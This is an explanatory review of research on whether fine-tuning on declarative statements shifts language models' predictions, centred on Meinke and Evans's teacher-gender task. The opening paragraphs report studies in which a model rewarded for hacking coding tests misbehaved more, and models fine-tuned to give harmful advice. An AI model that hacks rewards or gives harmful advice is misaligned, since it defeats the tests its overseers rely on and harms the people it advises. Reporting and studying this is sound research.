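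Researchers put the same message into about 56,000 documents, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them and then rewarded the model for hacking coding tests. Before the reward training, the documents seemed to have worked, because the model approved of reward hacking much more often than the original model did, including in tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues and under hostile questioning. Yet once it had learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale of misalignment, while the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

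Another set of documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, an association the model did not already have. Models trained on these documents and then rewarded for hacking did adopt the views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably steer later learning when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they must override an existing one, here the link between cheating and bad character. In both cases, the model's answers before the later training appeared to reflect the documents' message, so they did not reveal whether that training would produce the result the documents described.

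O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a new token to avoid existing associations. They wrote documents describing AI systems that behave unsafely in a mode named by this token and normally otherwise. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents, then fine-tuned it on harmful financial, medical and sports advice with prompts that placed it in that mode. When tested without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%.

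The effect of adding documents was substantial, and it fits the idea that creating new associations is easier than replacing old ones. But the method did not work reliably on models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and a plain instruction in the training prompt, without any documents, reduced harmful advice more than the documents did.

It is also unclear whether stated facts caused the shift. Most of the documents consisted of a sample conversation in which an AI behaves badly, followed by a commentary explaining that it did so because of the special mode, so the model saw examples as well as assertions. Some of the benefit did extend beyond the examples, since documents about deception or helping malicious users also reduced harmful advice, though they were not about giving risky advice.

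## Whether the shift reflects meaning or shared words

A model could shift its predictions about Italian teachers without using the statements' meaning. Training on "The teaching profession in Italy is largely occupied by women" strengthens the connections that help predict "women" after "Italy". If the same connections are active when the model writes a profile, "Female" will become more likely whenever "Italy" is in the prompt. A sentence such as "Italy has never counted its female teachers" might have the same effect, although it gives no information about how many there are.

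If shared words cause the shift, a developer can predict it by counting which words occur together in the training data. But a text that shifts predictions through its meaning can change a model's behaviour even when the situation is described in entirely different words, and a keyword search for those words will not find the text.

### Balancing the words

Meinke and Evans anticipated this objection when they prepared the statements. As in the weather task, half of the 200 sentences about each country affirm the claim and half deny the opposite. Each country therefore appears with words for women about as often as with words for men, whichever gender its statements support. A model that learned only which words occur together would make "Female" and "Male" more likely by about the same amount for Italy, and the DAE would be close to zero.

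The balance is only approximate, and counting words ignores their order. A language model predicts each word from the words before it. In the sentence about the teaching profession, "women" comes after "Italy", so training on it directly strengthens the prediction of "women" from "Italy". Another template gives "There are scarcely any male teachers present in Italy", where the gender comes first, so training on it does not teach the model to predict "male" from "Italy". If the affirmative sentences named the country first more often than the denials did, a model that only matched words would still shift in the right direction. The paper does not report how often each order occurs.

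Shared words are less likely to explain the shift in the refusal experiment. Its outcome words, "Sure" and "Sorry", don't appear in the example statement that Meinke and Evans gave GPT-4 to paraphrase, that chat bots should always refuse to answer questions about a topic. To make "Sorry" more likely after a question about toes, for instance, the model has to connect refusing with apologising. This connection may be a learned association, since the model was trained on many refusals that begin with an apology, but it doesn't depend on identical words.

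### Four tests on the teacher task

Meinke and Evans also ran four tests that each removed some of the words shared by the statements and the profiles.

In one experiment, models that had already been trained received prompts that named a country's capital instead of the country, for example "Teacher from Rome:" instead of "Teacher from Italy:". No training profile had started with a city, but the models still wrote profiles in the usual format.

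Another test did the opposite, training new models on statements that never named the country. Each statement instead named one of the country's four or five largest cities, picked at random, and the prompt then named the country. Even a model that understood every sentence might shift its predictions less on this test, because Italy as a whole may not resemble Rome and Milan. The capital-city test is fairer in this respect, since a claim about almost all teachers in Italy should also hold for Rome.

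The other two tests dealt with the gender words. In one, the statements used only "man", "men", "woman" and "women", so that "Male" and "Female" never appeared with the country. In the other, the profiles gave the teacher's name before the gender. Most names indicate a gender, so once a model has written "Maria", the name largely determines that "Female" will follow. This test required sampling whole profiles, which was too expensive with GPT-3, so Meinke and Evans ran it only on Llama-2 7B.

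The table gives the DAE in nats for models trained on demonstrations and unrealized statements. An asterisk marks averages from fewer than eight runs.

| Test | Word no longer shared | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | none | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Prompt names the capital | country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statements name only cities | country | 0.22 | 0.45* |
| Statements without "male" and "female" | gender | 0.35 | 1.06* |
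| Name before gender | gender | not run | 0.87* |

The figures with asterisks are less certain. According to Meinke and Evans's table of results, they come from four runs each, although the text describes a single run with 12 countries for the last test. Averages over so few runs vary widely. GPT-3, for example, averaged 0.69 over four runs and 0.52 over eight. Chance could therefore account for much of Llama's drop from 1.46 to 1.06. Its drop to 0.35 with capital cities is much more reliable, because that test used all eight runs and the same trained models as the original task.

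The last result, 0.87, also depends heavily on the 99.9% cap for countries where every sampled teacher had the same gender. A single country that went from 80% to the cap would add about 5.5 nats to the total. That would add 0.46 to an average over 12 countries, more than half of the reported effect. Meinke and Evans don't report how many countries reached the cap.

### Related words

Matching identical words cannot be the whole explanation for these results. When "Italy" is missing from the prompt or "female" from the statements, the model has no identical pair of words to connect, yet all seven averages in the four tests are positive.

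The shift could still come from associations between related words. "Women" and "female" occur in similar contexts, so a language model represents them in similar ways, and "Rome" often appears next to "Italy" in its training text. Training that strengthens the link from "Italy" to "women" could therefore also strengthen the links from "Italy" to "Female" and from "Rome" to "women". Rewording the statements cannot rule this out, because a statement about Italian teachers has to mention something related to Italy and something related to gender. The balance between affirmations and denials is a better safeguard because it puts "men" near "Italy" as often as "women", so associations with related words should roughly cancel too.

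The smaller effects also mean that word matching could explain part of the original result. If the models had simply learned that teachers in Italy are women, a prompt about Rome should have shifted their predictions nearly as much. In that test, the effect fell by about 40% for GPT-3 and about 76% for Llama-2 7B. Part of this drop may have another cause, because the model must also recall that Rome is in Italy, and it may often fail to combine the two facts without writing them down. Still, the country's name may have caused most of Llama's original shift.

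Meinke and Evans conclude that their experiments are evidence of "rudimentary reasoning abilities". The tests don't support a conclusion that strong, because a chain of associations from Rome to Italy to women would produce the same numbers as a simple inference.

The effects of meaning and shared words are hard to separate, even in experiments designed to study the difference. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. For a fifth of the people, the training data contained two facts, such as where they live and which language they speak. For the rest, it contained only the first, and the model had to predict the second. Some pairings were real, such as Paris with French, while others were arbitrary, such as a country with a programming language or a sport with a type of music.

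All five models learned the real pairings almost perfectly. Among ten candidate answers, the correct one had an average rank between 0 and 0.13, where 0 is the top. The models learned the arbitrary pairings less well, but in 17 of 20 cases the average rank was below 2, the rank expected from random guessing among the five answers of the right type, though a few were only just below it. The models could learn a pairing from as few as four people. Huang and colleagues also analysed a simplified one-layer network and traced the behaviour to training's bias towards simple solutions, which reuse one link between two facts for everyone instead of storing each person's facts separately.

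They call the arbitrary cases hallucination, because living in a certain country doesn't cause anyone to use Java. This seems too harsh, since if everyone from that country in the data writes Java, it is reasonable to guess that the next person does too. The experiment does show that a model can apply a learned fact to a new question without any sensible connection between the two. A successful transfer from statements to profiles is therefore weak evidence that the model understood why one is relevant to the other.

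### Words that leak into other topics

A model can also start using a newly learned word where the training text doesn't justify it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, call this "priming", after the psychological effect in which seeing one thing influences the response to a related one. They used a language model to write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts ranged from simple true facts to randomly shuffled words. One claims that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion.

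Sun and colleagues trained a model on one text at a time by inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. They then divided the probability of the keyword after training by its probability before training, using unrelated phrases on the same theme that the keyword could follow, such as "The color of polluted water is". After learning the sentence about joy, the model gave vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker for phrases about a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

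The keyword's probability in its text before training best predicted the leak. Keywords that the model had given a probability below about one in a thousand usually leaked into other answers, and those above that level had little effect. This held for three model families, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough for the pattern to appear. When the experimenters put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the keyword's probability predicted the leak much less well.

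Sun and colleagues also tested whether surprise causes the leak. To the 48 texts with the strongest priming, they added sentences that introduced the surprising idea gradually, so that the keyword was less unexpected. The leak fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. The content stayed roughly the same, so the leak must depend heavily on how the text presents a word as well as on what it claims. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. In PaLM-2, the leak grew as the model memorised the text, but in Gemma and Llama the two were not clearly linked.

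This is close to what the sceptical explanation of the teacher results requires, since "color" appears in both the text and the question, and the keyword becomes more likely. It makes that explanation more plausible, but two features of the teacher task are evidence against it. First, a general leak of "female" into all profiles would cancel out in the DAE, as any general drift would. Second, "men" and "women" are both unsurprising words in a sentence about the gender of teachers, so their probabilities before training were probably far above one in a thousand, where Sun and colleagues found little priming.

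The experiments with thousands of documents are more prone to leaks. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents with a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval in the United States. In one example, the model brings up Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The web pages and tags in the training data made such mentions rarer but did not eliminate them. Slocum and colleagues also told the models that they had recently been trained on some false information and asked them to identify it, then repeated the question with "true" in place of "false". The models mentioned the implanted topic at similar rates in both cases, which suggests that the topic came readily to them whether or not they treated it as true.

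Leaks cannot easily explain all of those results, though. The model trained on a false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Deriving that change from the law alone would require working out how gravity affects orbits. But the generated documents also described consequences of the law, so some of them may have stated the connection already.

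### Negated statements

Denials are the clearest test of whether the shift reflects meaning or shared words. Training on "Almost no teachers in Italy are men" should make "Female" more likely if the model responds to the sentence's meaning, but "Male" more likely if it responds only to the nearby words. Meinke and Evans trained on affirmations and denials together and report only the combined effect, which is compatible with either result. For example, if the two effects add, a total shift of 0.5 nats in the right direction could come from 0.25 nats each, or from 0.9 nats in the right direction from affirmations and 0.4 nats in the wrong direction from denials. Training a model on the denials alone would distinguish these cases.

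There is evidence that models can learn a statement without learning how it differs from its negation. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on facts about invented places, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", with ten phrasings of each fact. The fine-tuned models gave "Copperton" a much higher probability than other cities, but that probability was about the same after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

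A second set of models learned the same facts indirectly. Their texts gave each of several cities a colour and then stated the colour of Andoria's capital, so Copperton appeared with Andoria no more often than other cities did. These models did distinguish "is" from "is not", and they were much better at using the facts. Both versions of Llama 3 8B answered direct questions perfectly, but when a question required two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the model trained on plain statements was right 38.8% of the time and the model trained on indirect texts 92.5%.

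The model trained on plain statements had still learned something it could use, since it answered 58.2% of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues then reset parts of the network to their state before fine-tuning. They found that this model's direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while its multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. One model can therefore hold both a strong word association and a weaker usable fact. A similar mixture would fit the teacher results, where the shift was large for "Italy" and smaller for "Rome".

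Zhang and colleagues' plain statements contained no denials, however, so their models could predict every sentence without learning anything about "not". A model trained on Meinke and Evans's statements can't ignore the quantity in the same way, because it has to take "all" and "no" into account to correctly complete both "Almost all teachers in Italy are" and "Almost no teachers in Italy are". Training therefore rewards the model for combining the quantity with the country, though it may still fail to use the result when it writes a profile.

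Models have difficulty with negation in training, but not because they are generally unable to read it. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 correctly judged every negated statement about geography given in the prompt. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B answered "False" to almost all of them, but a simple classifier applied to its internal activations could separate the true statements from the false ones. Further training corrected its answers.

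Another way to test denial is to label a whole document as false. Slocum and colleagues added a notice that a document was synthetic and false, which weakened its effect only for egregious claims. gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, ran informal fine-tuning tests inspired by a paper on "negation neglect" and similarly reports that a line such as "The document below is false" made little difference. Attributing the text to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert who calls it false, clearly reduced how far the model adopted the claims. gabeorosan suggests that these framings work better because they resemble texts from the model's original training.

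If the finding holds up, context has some effect on what a model learns from a sentence, since the false sentences were the same under every framing. But a label at the top of a document is a weaker form of denial than the one in the teacher statements. The label leaves the sentences below it unchanged, and the model is still trained to predict them. In "Almost no teachers in Italy are men", the denial is part of the sentence the model is trained to predict, so a model could learn from the denials about teachers even if labels had no effect on it.

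## Why the shift is small

No study has established why the statements shifted the models' predictions so little. The small amount of text is one likely reason, since later groups got much larger shifts from thousands of documents. But it doesn't explain why the demonstrations worked so much better in the same training run. In the refusal task, the model chose correctly for 95% of the unseen items after only 24 demonstrations, although its existing tendency to refuse medical questions probably helped. Meinke and Evans used about 1,600 statements, with 200 phrasings for each of the other eight items, and these shifted the log-odds by only 0.58 nats.

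Several explanations are possible. More than one may be true, and nobody has yet run an experiment that separates them.

### Competition from the demonstrations

The model has just seen about 150 European teachers, four out of five of them men, which is good evidence for predicting "Male" for an Italian teacher. If this pattern keeps the shift small, the same statements should shift predictions more for countries where the model has no pattern to follow.

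The two Asian countries in each teacher run were of this kind, but Meinke and Evans give no separate results for them. Their chart of probabilities shows only the countries where statements and profiles conflict.

Competition explains a small DAE only if the demonstrations make the model use the statements less. The two could instead have independent effects, which would leave the DAE unchanged. Suppose the profiles lower the log-odds of "Female" for Italy by 1.4 nats and the statements raise them by 0.5. The model would still describe most Italian teachers as men, but the statements would have had their full effect, since they would have shifted the prediction for Japan by the same 0.5 nats.

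The weather and refusal results are evidence against this explanation. The model had no strong weather prediction for the statements to overcome, yet the average shift for the two unseen months was only 0.34 nats. Raising the predicted chance of rain in November from 53% to 90% would have taken about 2.1 nats. The shift was larger on the refusal task, which had the firmest pattern of all, though that task used a different model.

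Only the failed experiment with alternating years fits the competition explanation well, and its four runs are too few to outweigh the other results.

### Statements and profiles in different formats

In training, each statement followed an empty prompt, while each profile followed a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:". A model can predict the statements by learning how sentences about Italy continue, and the profiles by learning how the continents differ. Training never rewards it for using the statements to predict the profiles, or the profiles to predict the statements.

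Llama-2 7B sometimes repeated a statement from its training data instead of applying it to a profile. In the test where the teacher's name came before the gender, Meinke and Evans found that the models trained with statements sometimes responded to the prompt for a profile with a statement about the country. Up to a tenth of their outputs contained no gender, compared with 0.3% for the model trained on profiles alone.

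*Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a more extreme failure. The experimenters trained models on biographies of 100,000 people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of those people. The models had memorised the biographies, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact, but they could answer almost no questions about the other half. This was still true when a model had been trained on each person's biography 1,350 times. The models answered more of these questions correctly when the experimenters augmented the biographies, for example by rewording them.

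Meinke and Evans had already reworded their statements, so that problem should have been less severe. But the models in the biography experiment also practised turning biographies into answers, with half of the people as examples. A model trained on profiles and unrealized statements gets no such practice, because no country has both a statement and a profile. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a much simpler network, suggests that this practice matters. Fine-tuning that network doesn't have to revisit every stored fact, but facts can remain inaccessible in the new format unless it covers enough of the relations and phrasings in which the network learned them.

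In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) measured how much is lost when a model learns facts by fine-tuning, by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same data either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One data set introduced fictional celebrities by name and then described them, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was right almost every time when the data was in its prompt, but its accuracy after fine-tuning was close to zero. This was worse than guessing because the model always chose names it had learned to produce as answers during training.

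The gap was smaller in other tests. Fine-tuning on 69 short syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", beat chance, possibly through word association, but putting them in the prompt worked much better. With 2,200 documents about a connected system of 110 categories, the prompt had only a moderate advantage. The prompt hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the data.

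Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model read the training data in its prompt and write out what followed from it, including reversed versions of the sentences. Adding these inferred sentences to the fine-tuning data closed much of the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the one with the original data in its prompt. The added sentences stated only conclusions that the model could draw from the data in its prompt but did not draw from fine-tuning alone.

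For the teacher task, an inferred sentence might be "A profile of a teacher from Italy will probably begin with the word 'Female'". If the difference in format keeps the shift small, adding such sentences should increase it considerably. Meinke and Evans did not try this, nor do they report a test with the original statements in the prompt. If a model still gave "Female" only a 30% chance with the statements in the prompt, the cause would have to be something other than fine-tuning.

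The comparison is limited evidence about the 2023 result because Lampinen and colleagues used one model and mostly nonsense words, and their data contained no demonstrations that conflicted with the stated facts. They also scored which answer the model preferred, so a modest change in probability could have left the score unchanged or flipped it.

### Statements as partly reliable evidence

A model might use the statements correctly but give them little weight. Similarly, a person who had met mostly male teachers all over Europe, and then read that nearly all Italian teachers are women, might reasonably estimate that the share of women among Italian teachers is somewhere in between.

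One way to express this is as a weighted average. Let w be the weight of the statement, with 20% as the chance of a woman according to the profiles and 90% according to the statement:

probability of "Female" = (1 − w) × 20% + w × 90%

GPT-3's average shift would raise the probability from 20% to about 30%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.14. Llama-2 7B's average shift would raise it from 20% to about 52%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.45.

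These weights are only illustrative, because the calculation treats the published shifts, which are averages over all six countries, as shifts for Italy. A fixed weight would produce very different shifts for different countries. Suppose that the model starts from 50% for the Asian countries and that every statement implies a probability of 90%. With a weight of 0.27, the log-odds would move by 0.93 nats where the statement conflicts with the profiles, by 0.44 for the Asian countries and by 0.18 where the two agree. These shifts average to the observed 0.52. By the same calculation, Llama's weight would be 0.76. The models may therefore have given the statements considerably more weight than the simple calculation suggests.

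Results for each continent would also help distinguish between three possibilities. If the model gives every statement the same weight, the shift should be largest where statements and profiles conflict. If demonstrations suppress the statements, the shift should be larger for the Asian countries than for the countries where statements and profiles conflict. If the effects of statements and demonstrations add up in log-odds, the shift should be the same everywhere.

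A model that discounts statements should discount them less when given evidence that they are accurate. The realized statements were meant to provide this evidence, but their results were mixed.

| Task and model | DAE with unrealized statements only | DAE with realized statements added |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Llama-2 7B Chat | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Teachers, GPT-3 (175 billion) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Teachers, davinci-002 (4 runs) | 0.46 | 0.35 |
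| Teachers, Llama-2 7B | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| Teachers, Llama-2 13B | 0.99 | 1.12 |

The two decreases are well within the margin of error. The increases are small too, but adding realized statements raised the average in 22 of 25 comparisons across all the variants of the teacher task in Meinke and Evans's main table. On the original task, the two smallest GPT-3 models gained the most, at 0.30 and 0.38 nats, while the other four models gained between 0.12 and 0.15.

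In a discussion of these results, a reader suggested to Evans that training might come close to Bayesian reasoning, in which a model weighs new evidence against what it already knows according to the rules of probability. Evans answered that the ideal Bayesian result is hard to determine, partly because it depends on the model's starting beliefs. He also gave two reasons to doubt that the models were close to it. GPT-3 and Llama-2 have fairly similar abilities but responded to the statements to different degrees, and the realized statements should have had a larger effect than they did.

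A rough calculation shows why he expected a larger shift. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.14 to the statements being reliable and treats unreliable statements as giving the right gender half the time. Each country whose statement turns out to be right then doubles the odds that the statements are reliable. After four such countries, the probability would be about 0.72, and the shift for a conflicting country would rise from about half a nat to more than two nats.

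However, the realized statements may have been poor evidence. They had to match the demonstrations, which followed the general pattern, so a realized statement about France could only repeat what the other European profiles already suggested. The model never saw a statement correctly identify an exception, which it would need to see before relying on the one about Italy. In the refusal task, the realized statements about body parts could only repeat the rule that the assistant refuses, which some of the unrealized statements contradict. A small effect is therefore less surprising than Evans suggested.

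His other reason is also questionable, because two models can start with different beliefs and both reason well. The reader added that even a correct Bayesian update would be very small, because the original training data far outweighs a few hundred new sentences. If so, a small shift alone is not evidence of poor reasoning.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that models can learn whom to trust. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions that linked each string to a person, along with questions and answers about the strings. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the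 answers, and those with the second never did.

In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new strings. It later answered questions about these strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them when answering. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the first-stage tags uninformative, the choice of tag no longer affected its answers.

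The differences were small, though, and the model learned only imprecisely which definitions to trust. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on strings with false definitions than on strings with no definition, so it had absorbed some of the false information even though this made its training answers worse. In a more direct test, which asked for the name behind each string, new definitions with an unfamiliar tag worked better than new definitions with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

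In this experiment, a reliable definition gave the model information that it could otherwise only infer from the answers about that string. This made the definition useful for predicting further answers, unlike a sentence saying that most French teachers are men. A fairer test of trust in the teacher task would include statements about exceptions that also appear in the data, such as a few European countries whose profiles show mostly women.

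### Knowing a rate and sampling at that rate

Even a model that fully accepts a stated rate might not produce outputs at that rate. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the first option in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

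Across five tasks, the distance between the model's outputs and the requested probabilities was 0.52 with plain sampling and 0.03 with description, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Rewording the request or having the model reason step by step first made little difference.

Something similar could have happened in the teacher task. A fine-tuned model might give 90% as the share of Italian teachers who are women and still write "Female" in only 30% of profiles. Asking the models for the percentage would test this, but Meinke and Evans don't report doing so. An answer near 90% would mean that the model had accepted the claim without applying it, while an answer near 30% would suggest that it had discounted the claim.

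There are good reasons to doubt that poor sampling is the main cause. Jang and colleagues found the problem mostly in models trained to follow instructions. Before this training, models from three families were much closer to the requested rates, with average distances of about 0.2, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 after it. The GPT-3 models in the teacher task had no such training, and they roughly reproduced the 80% and 20% rates in the profiles, even for unseen countries. Evidently, they could produce outputs at a given rate if they learned it from demonstrations.

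The errors also go in the wrong direction to explain a small shift. GPT-4o became too certain, so a model that accepted the statements and had the same fault would write "Female" for nearly every Italian teacher, producing a very large DAE. The explanation fits the refusal task even less well, because the statements there said that the assistant should always answer or always refuse, and GPT-4o could easily follow an instruction to give the same output every time.

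Jang and colleagues put the rates in the prompt, whereas the 2023 models had to learn them from statements in training. The remaining, narrower possibility is that a base model can copy a rate from examples but can't turn a phrase such as "almost all" into a probability for the next token.

### Inference during training or at the time of the answer

These explanations leave open what happens inside the network. Meinke and Evans describe two possibilities. The model could store the sentence about Italian teachers and draw the conclusion only when it is prompted for a profile. Or training on the sentence could already change how the model represents Italy, so that the later answer needs no further inference.

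Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found evidence that a model makes inferences from fine-tuned facts when it answers a question. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asked which language people in John Doe's city speak. In their account, some parts of the network store the link from John Doe to Tokyo. Earlier parts use the question to retrieve that link, and later parts turn Tokyo into Japanese. The researchers call the parts that retrieve and process the stored fact "extractive structures".

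They tested this by restoring some layers to their state before fine-tuning and checking where the correct language ranked among the options, with 0 as the top rank. The fine-tuned model ranked it first. With the first 24 layers restored, the average rank worsened to 8.4, close to the original model's 9.25. Restoring the last eight layers did not worsen the rank.

The opposite happened when the new fact belonged to the second step, for example when the model had learned the name of Tokyo's mayor and had to say who runs the city with a certain temple. The average rank went from 1.8 to 6.3 when Feng and colleagues restored the late layers but hardly changed when they restored the early ones. A fact can therefore be in the network but in the wrong place for a particular question. When they let only the late layers learn, the model recalled every fact about where people lived but still did badly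 on the questions about language.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, a study that moves selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one, reports that a model can add a learned fact while it processes the name of the person or thing, or recall it at the last token before the answer. Sometimes either route is enough, and sometimes the model needs both. In "Teacher from Italy:", the two points would be the word "Italy" and the colon. The statements may have strengthened only one of these routes.

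Feng and colleagues also studied how the extractive structures arise. They invented a rule connecting two made-up relations, so that anyone linked to Tokyo by the first was linked to a tiger by the second. They then trained the model on 80 facts and their consequences in different orders. If the model learned the facts first, or both together, it could later apply the rule to new facts. If it was trained on all the consequences before the facts, it still learned the training set but applied the rule to new facts far less well. They conclude that a network learns to use stored facts when it is trained on the consequences of facts it has already learned.

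Unrealized statements may have weak effects partly because the model learns the profile format, "Teacher from Italy:" followed by a gender, during fine-tuning. It may therefore have no existing way to use a stored claim about a country to predict the first word of a profile. Realized statements should help it learn one, since the data contains both the claim and profiles that match it. But the model could predict those countries' profiles from the continent alone, so learning the connection would have done little to improve its predictions.

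Other evidence suggests that some of the generalization happens during training. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks from earlier papers. In one, the model learned from examples to choose risky options and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and recorded how these additions changed its internal activations. For most tasks, the change had nearly the same direction at every token, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Fine-tuning had in effect added a constant vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushed the model towards a general concept such as risk. Training such a vector directly worked about as well as LoRA or better.

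On this account, the apparent reasoning is fairly simple because the original model already connects the concept with many kinds of behaviour, and fine-tuning only has to push the model's activations towards that concept. A weak push would produce a small shift in its predictions.

However, a single constant vector cannot explain the teacher results, because a push towards "Female" in every profile would cancel out in the DAE. The model would need a different push for each country. Wang and colleagues did something similar by adding the vector only at the codename, in tasks where the model had to work out which real city or function the codename stood for. But their models learned from examples, so it is still unclear whether declarative statements produce such vectors.

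Krasheninnikov and colleagues also investigated why their model learned more from definitions tagged as reliable. They compared gradients, the directions in which a training example changes the weights. For new definitions with the reliable tag, the gradient was more closely aligned with the gradient for the matching questions, so learning the definition also improved the answers. In the standard set-up, a simple classifier could not determine which tag a definition had carried from the model's activations while it processed a question. This suggests that the difference probably arose when the model learned the definition, and that the model did not use the tag when it answered. They regard the explanation as incomplete.

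How a network stores its older knowledge may also help explain why demonstrations had so much influence. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models arbitrary labels based on facts the models had already learned. In one example, places in Europe have a crab as their emblem in an invented novel, and places in Asia have a zebra. The training data gives the emblems of some places but never states the rule, and the model then has to name the emblem of Munich.

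Across 11 models and 70 relations, success depended strongly on whether a simple linear classifier could read the underlying fact, here the continent, from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The correlation within each model was between 0.87 and 0.92, and still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the facts, how often the subjects appeared in its original training text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. Recall was a poorer predictor, so a model can recall a fact well and still be unable to build on it.

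The teacher profiles required almost the same generalisation, with "mostly male" in place of the crab. All the models managed it for unseen countries, which suggests that the continent was easy to read from their representation of a country. The demonstrations could therefore change the prediction for every European country at once, through a distinction the model already had. A claim about Italy alone could not change predictions this way. Mehri and Schütze did not test facts learned from statements, so this explanation of the 2023 results is a guess.

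The training settings may also explain some of the weakness. Feng and colleagues' models often drew conclusions from new facts only at certain learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. The reported results are for the rates that worked best. When Wang and colleagues trained additions to every layer, they got almost no out-of-context reasoning on the codename tasks. Training an addition to a single layer gave good results on some of these tasks, probably because the model overfitted less. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, performance fell as the number of examples per training step increased.

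Meinke and Evans report only one learning rate for their Llama models, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. Different training settings could account for part of the gap between Llama-2 7B's 1.46 nats and GPT-3's 0.52, and better settings might have produced larger shifts in both. Repeating the teacher task at several learning rates would be a simple way to test this.

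## Whether the shift grows with model size

Meinke and Evans found that the effect of the statements "increases surprisingly little with model size". They had expected larger models to rely more on the statements. In a study published three months earlier, which Evans also worked on, larger models acted on descriptions of Pangolin and other invented chatbots more often than smaller ones did. If the effect of the teacher profiles had grown in the same way, the half-nat shifts of 2023 would be a poor guide to the far larger models that followed.

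### The teacher task at four sizes

OpenAI offered GPT-3 for fine-tuning in four sizes, and Meinke and Evans ran the teacher task eight times on each. The table gives the average DAE in nats.

| Training data | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles and unrealized statements | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Realized statements added | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

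The shift from unrealized statements grew by 0.21 nats from the smallest model to the largest, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. That is about 0.08 nats per tenfold increase in size. If the stated gender had a 20% chance to begin with, the smallest model's shift would raise it to about 25% and the largest model's to about 30%. With realized statements added, the shift grew by only about 0.01 nats per tenfold increase. The paper gives the smallest model's size as both 330 million and 0.4 billion parameters, but the difference barely affects the trend.

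At 0.08 nats per tenfold increase in model size, size alone would hardly matter. GPT-3 would need nearly 40 more tenfold increases to cover the 3.6 nats between following the profiles and following the statements. Extrapolating that far isn't reliable, but it illustrates how slow the measured growth is.

The trend is uncertain because the averages vary considerably by chance. In the four-run comparison, davinci scored 0.69 ± 0.24 and its replacement, davinci-002, scored 0.46 ± 0.39. The difference of 0.23 nats is slightly larger than the whole gain from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, but its margin of error is about ±0.46. Meinke and Evans conclude that the two models behave similarly, but the data are also consistent with a large difference. The researchers don't give the size of davinci-002, so it can't be added to the trend.

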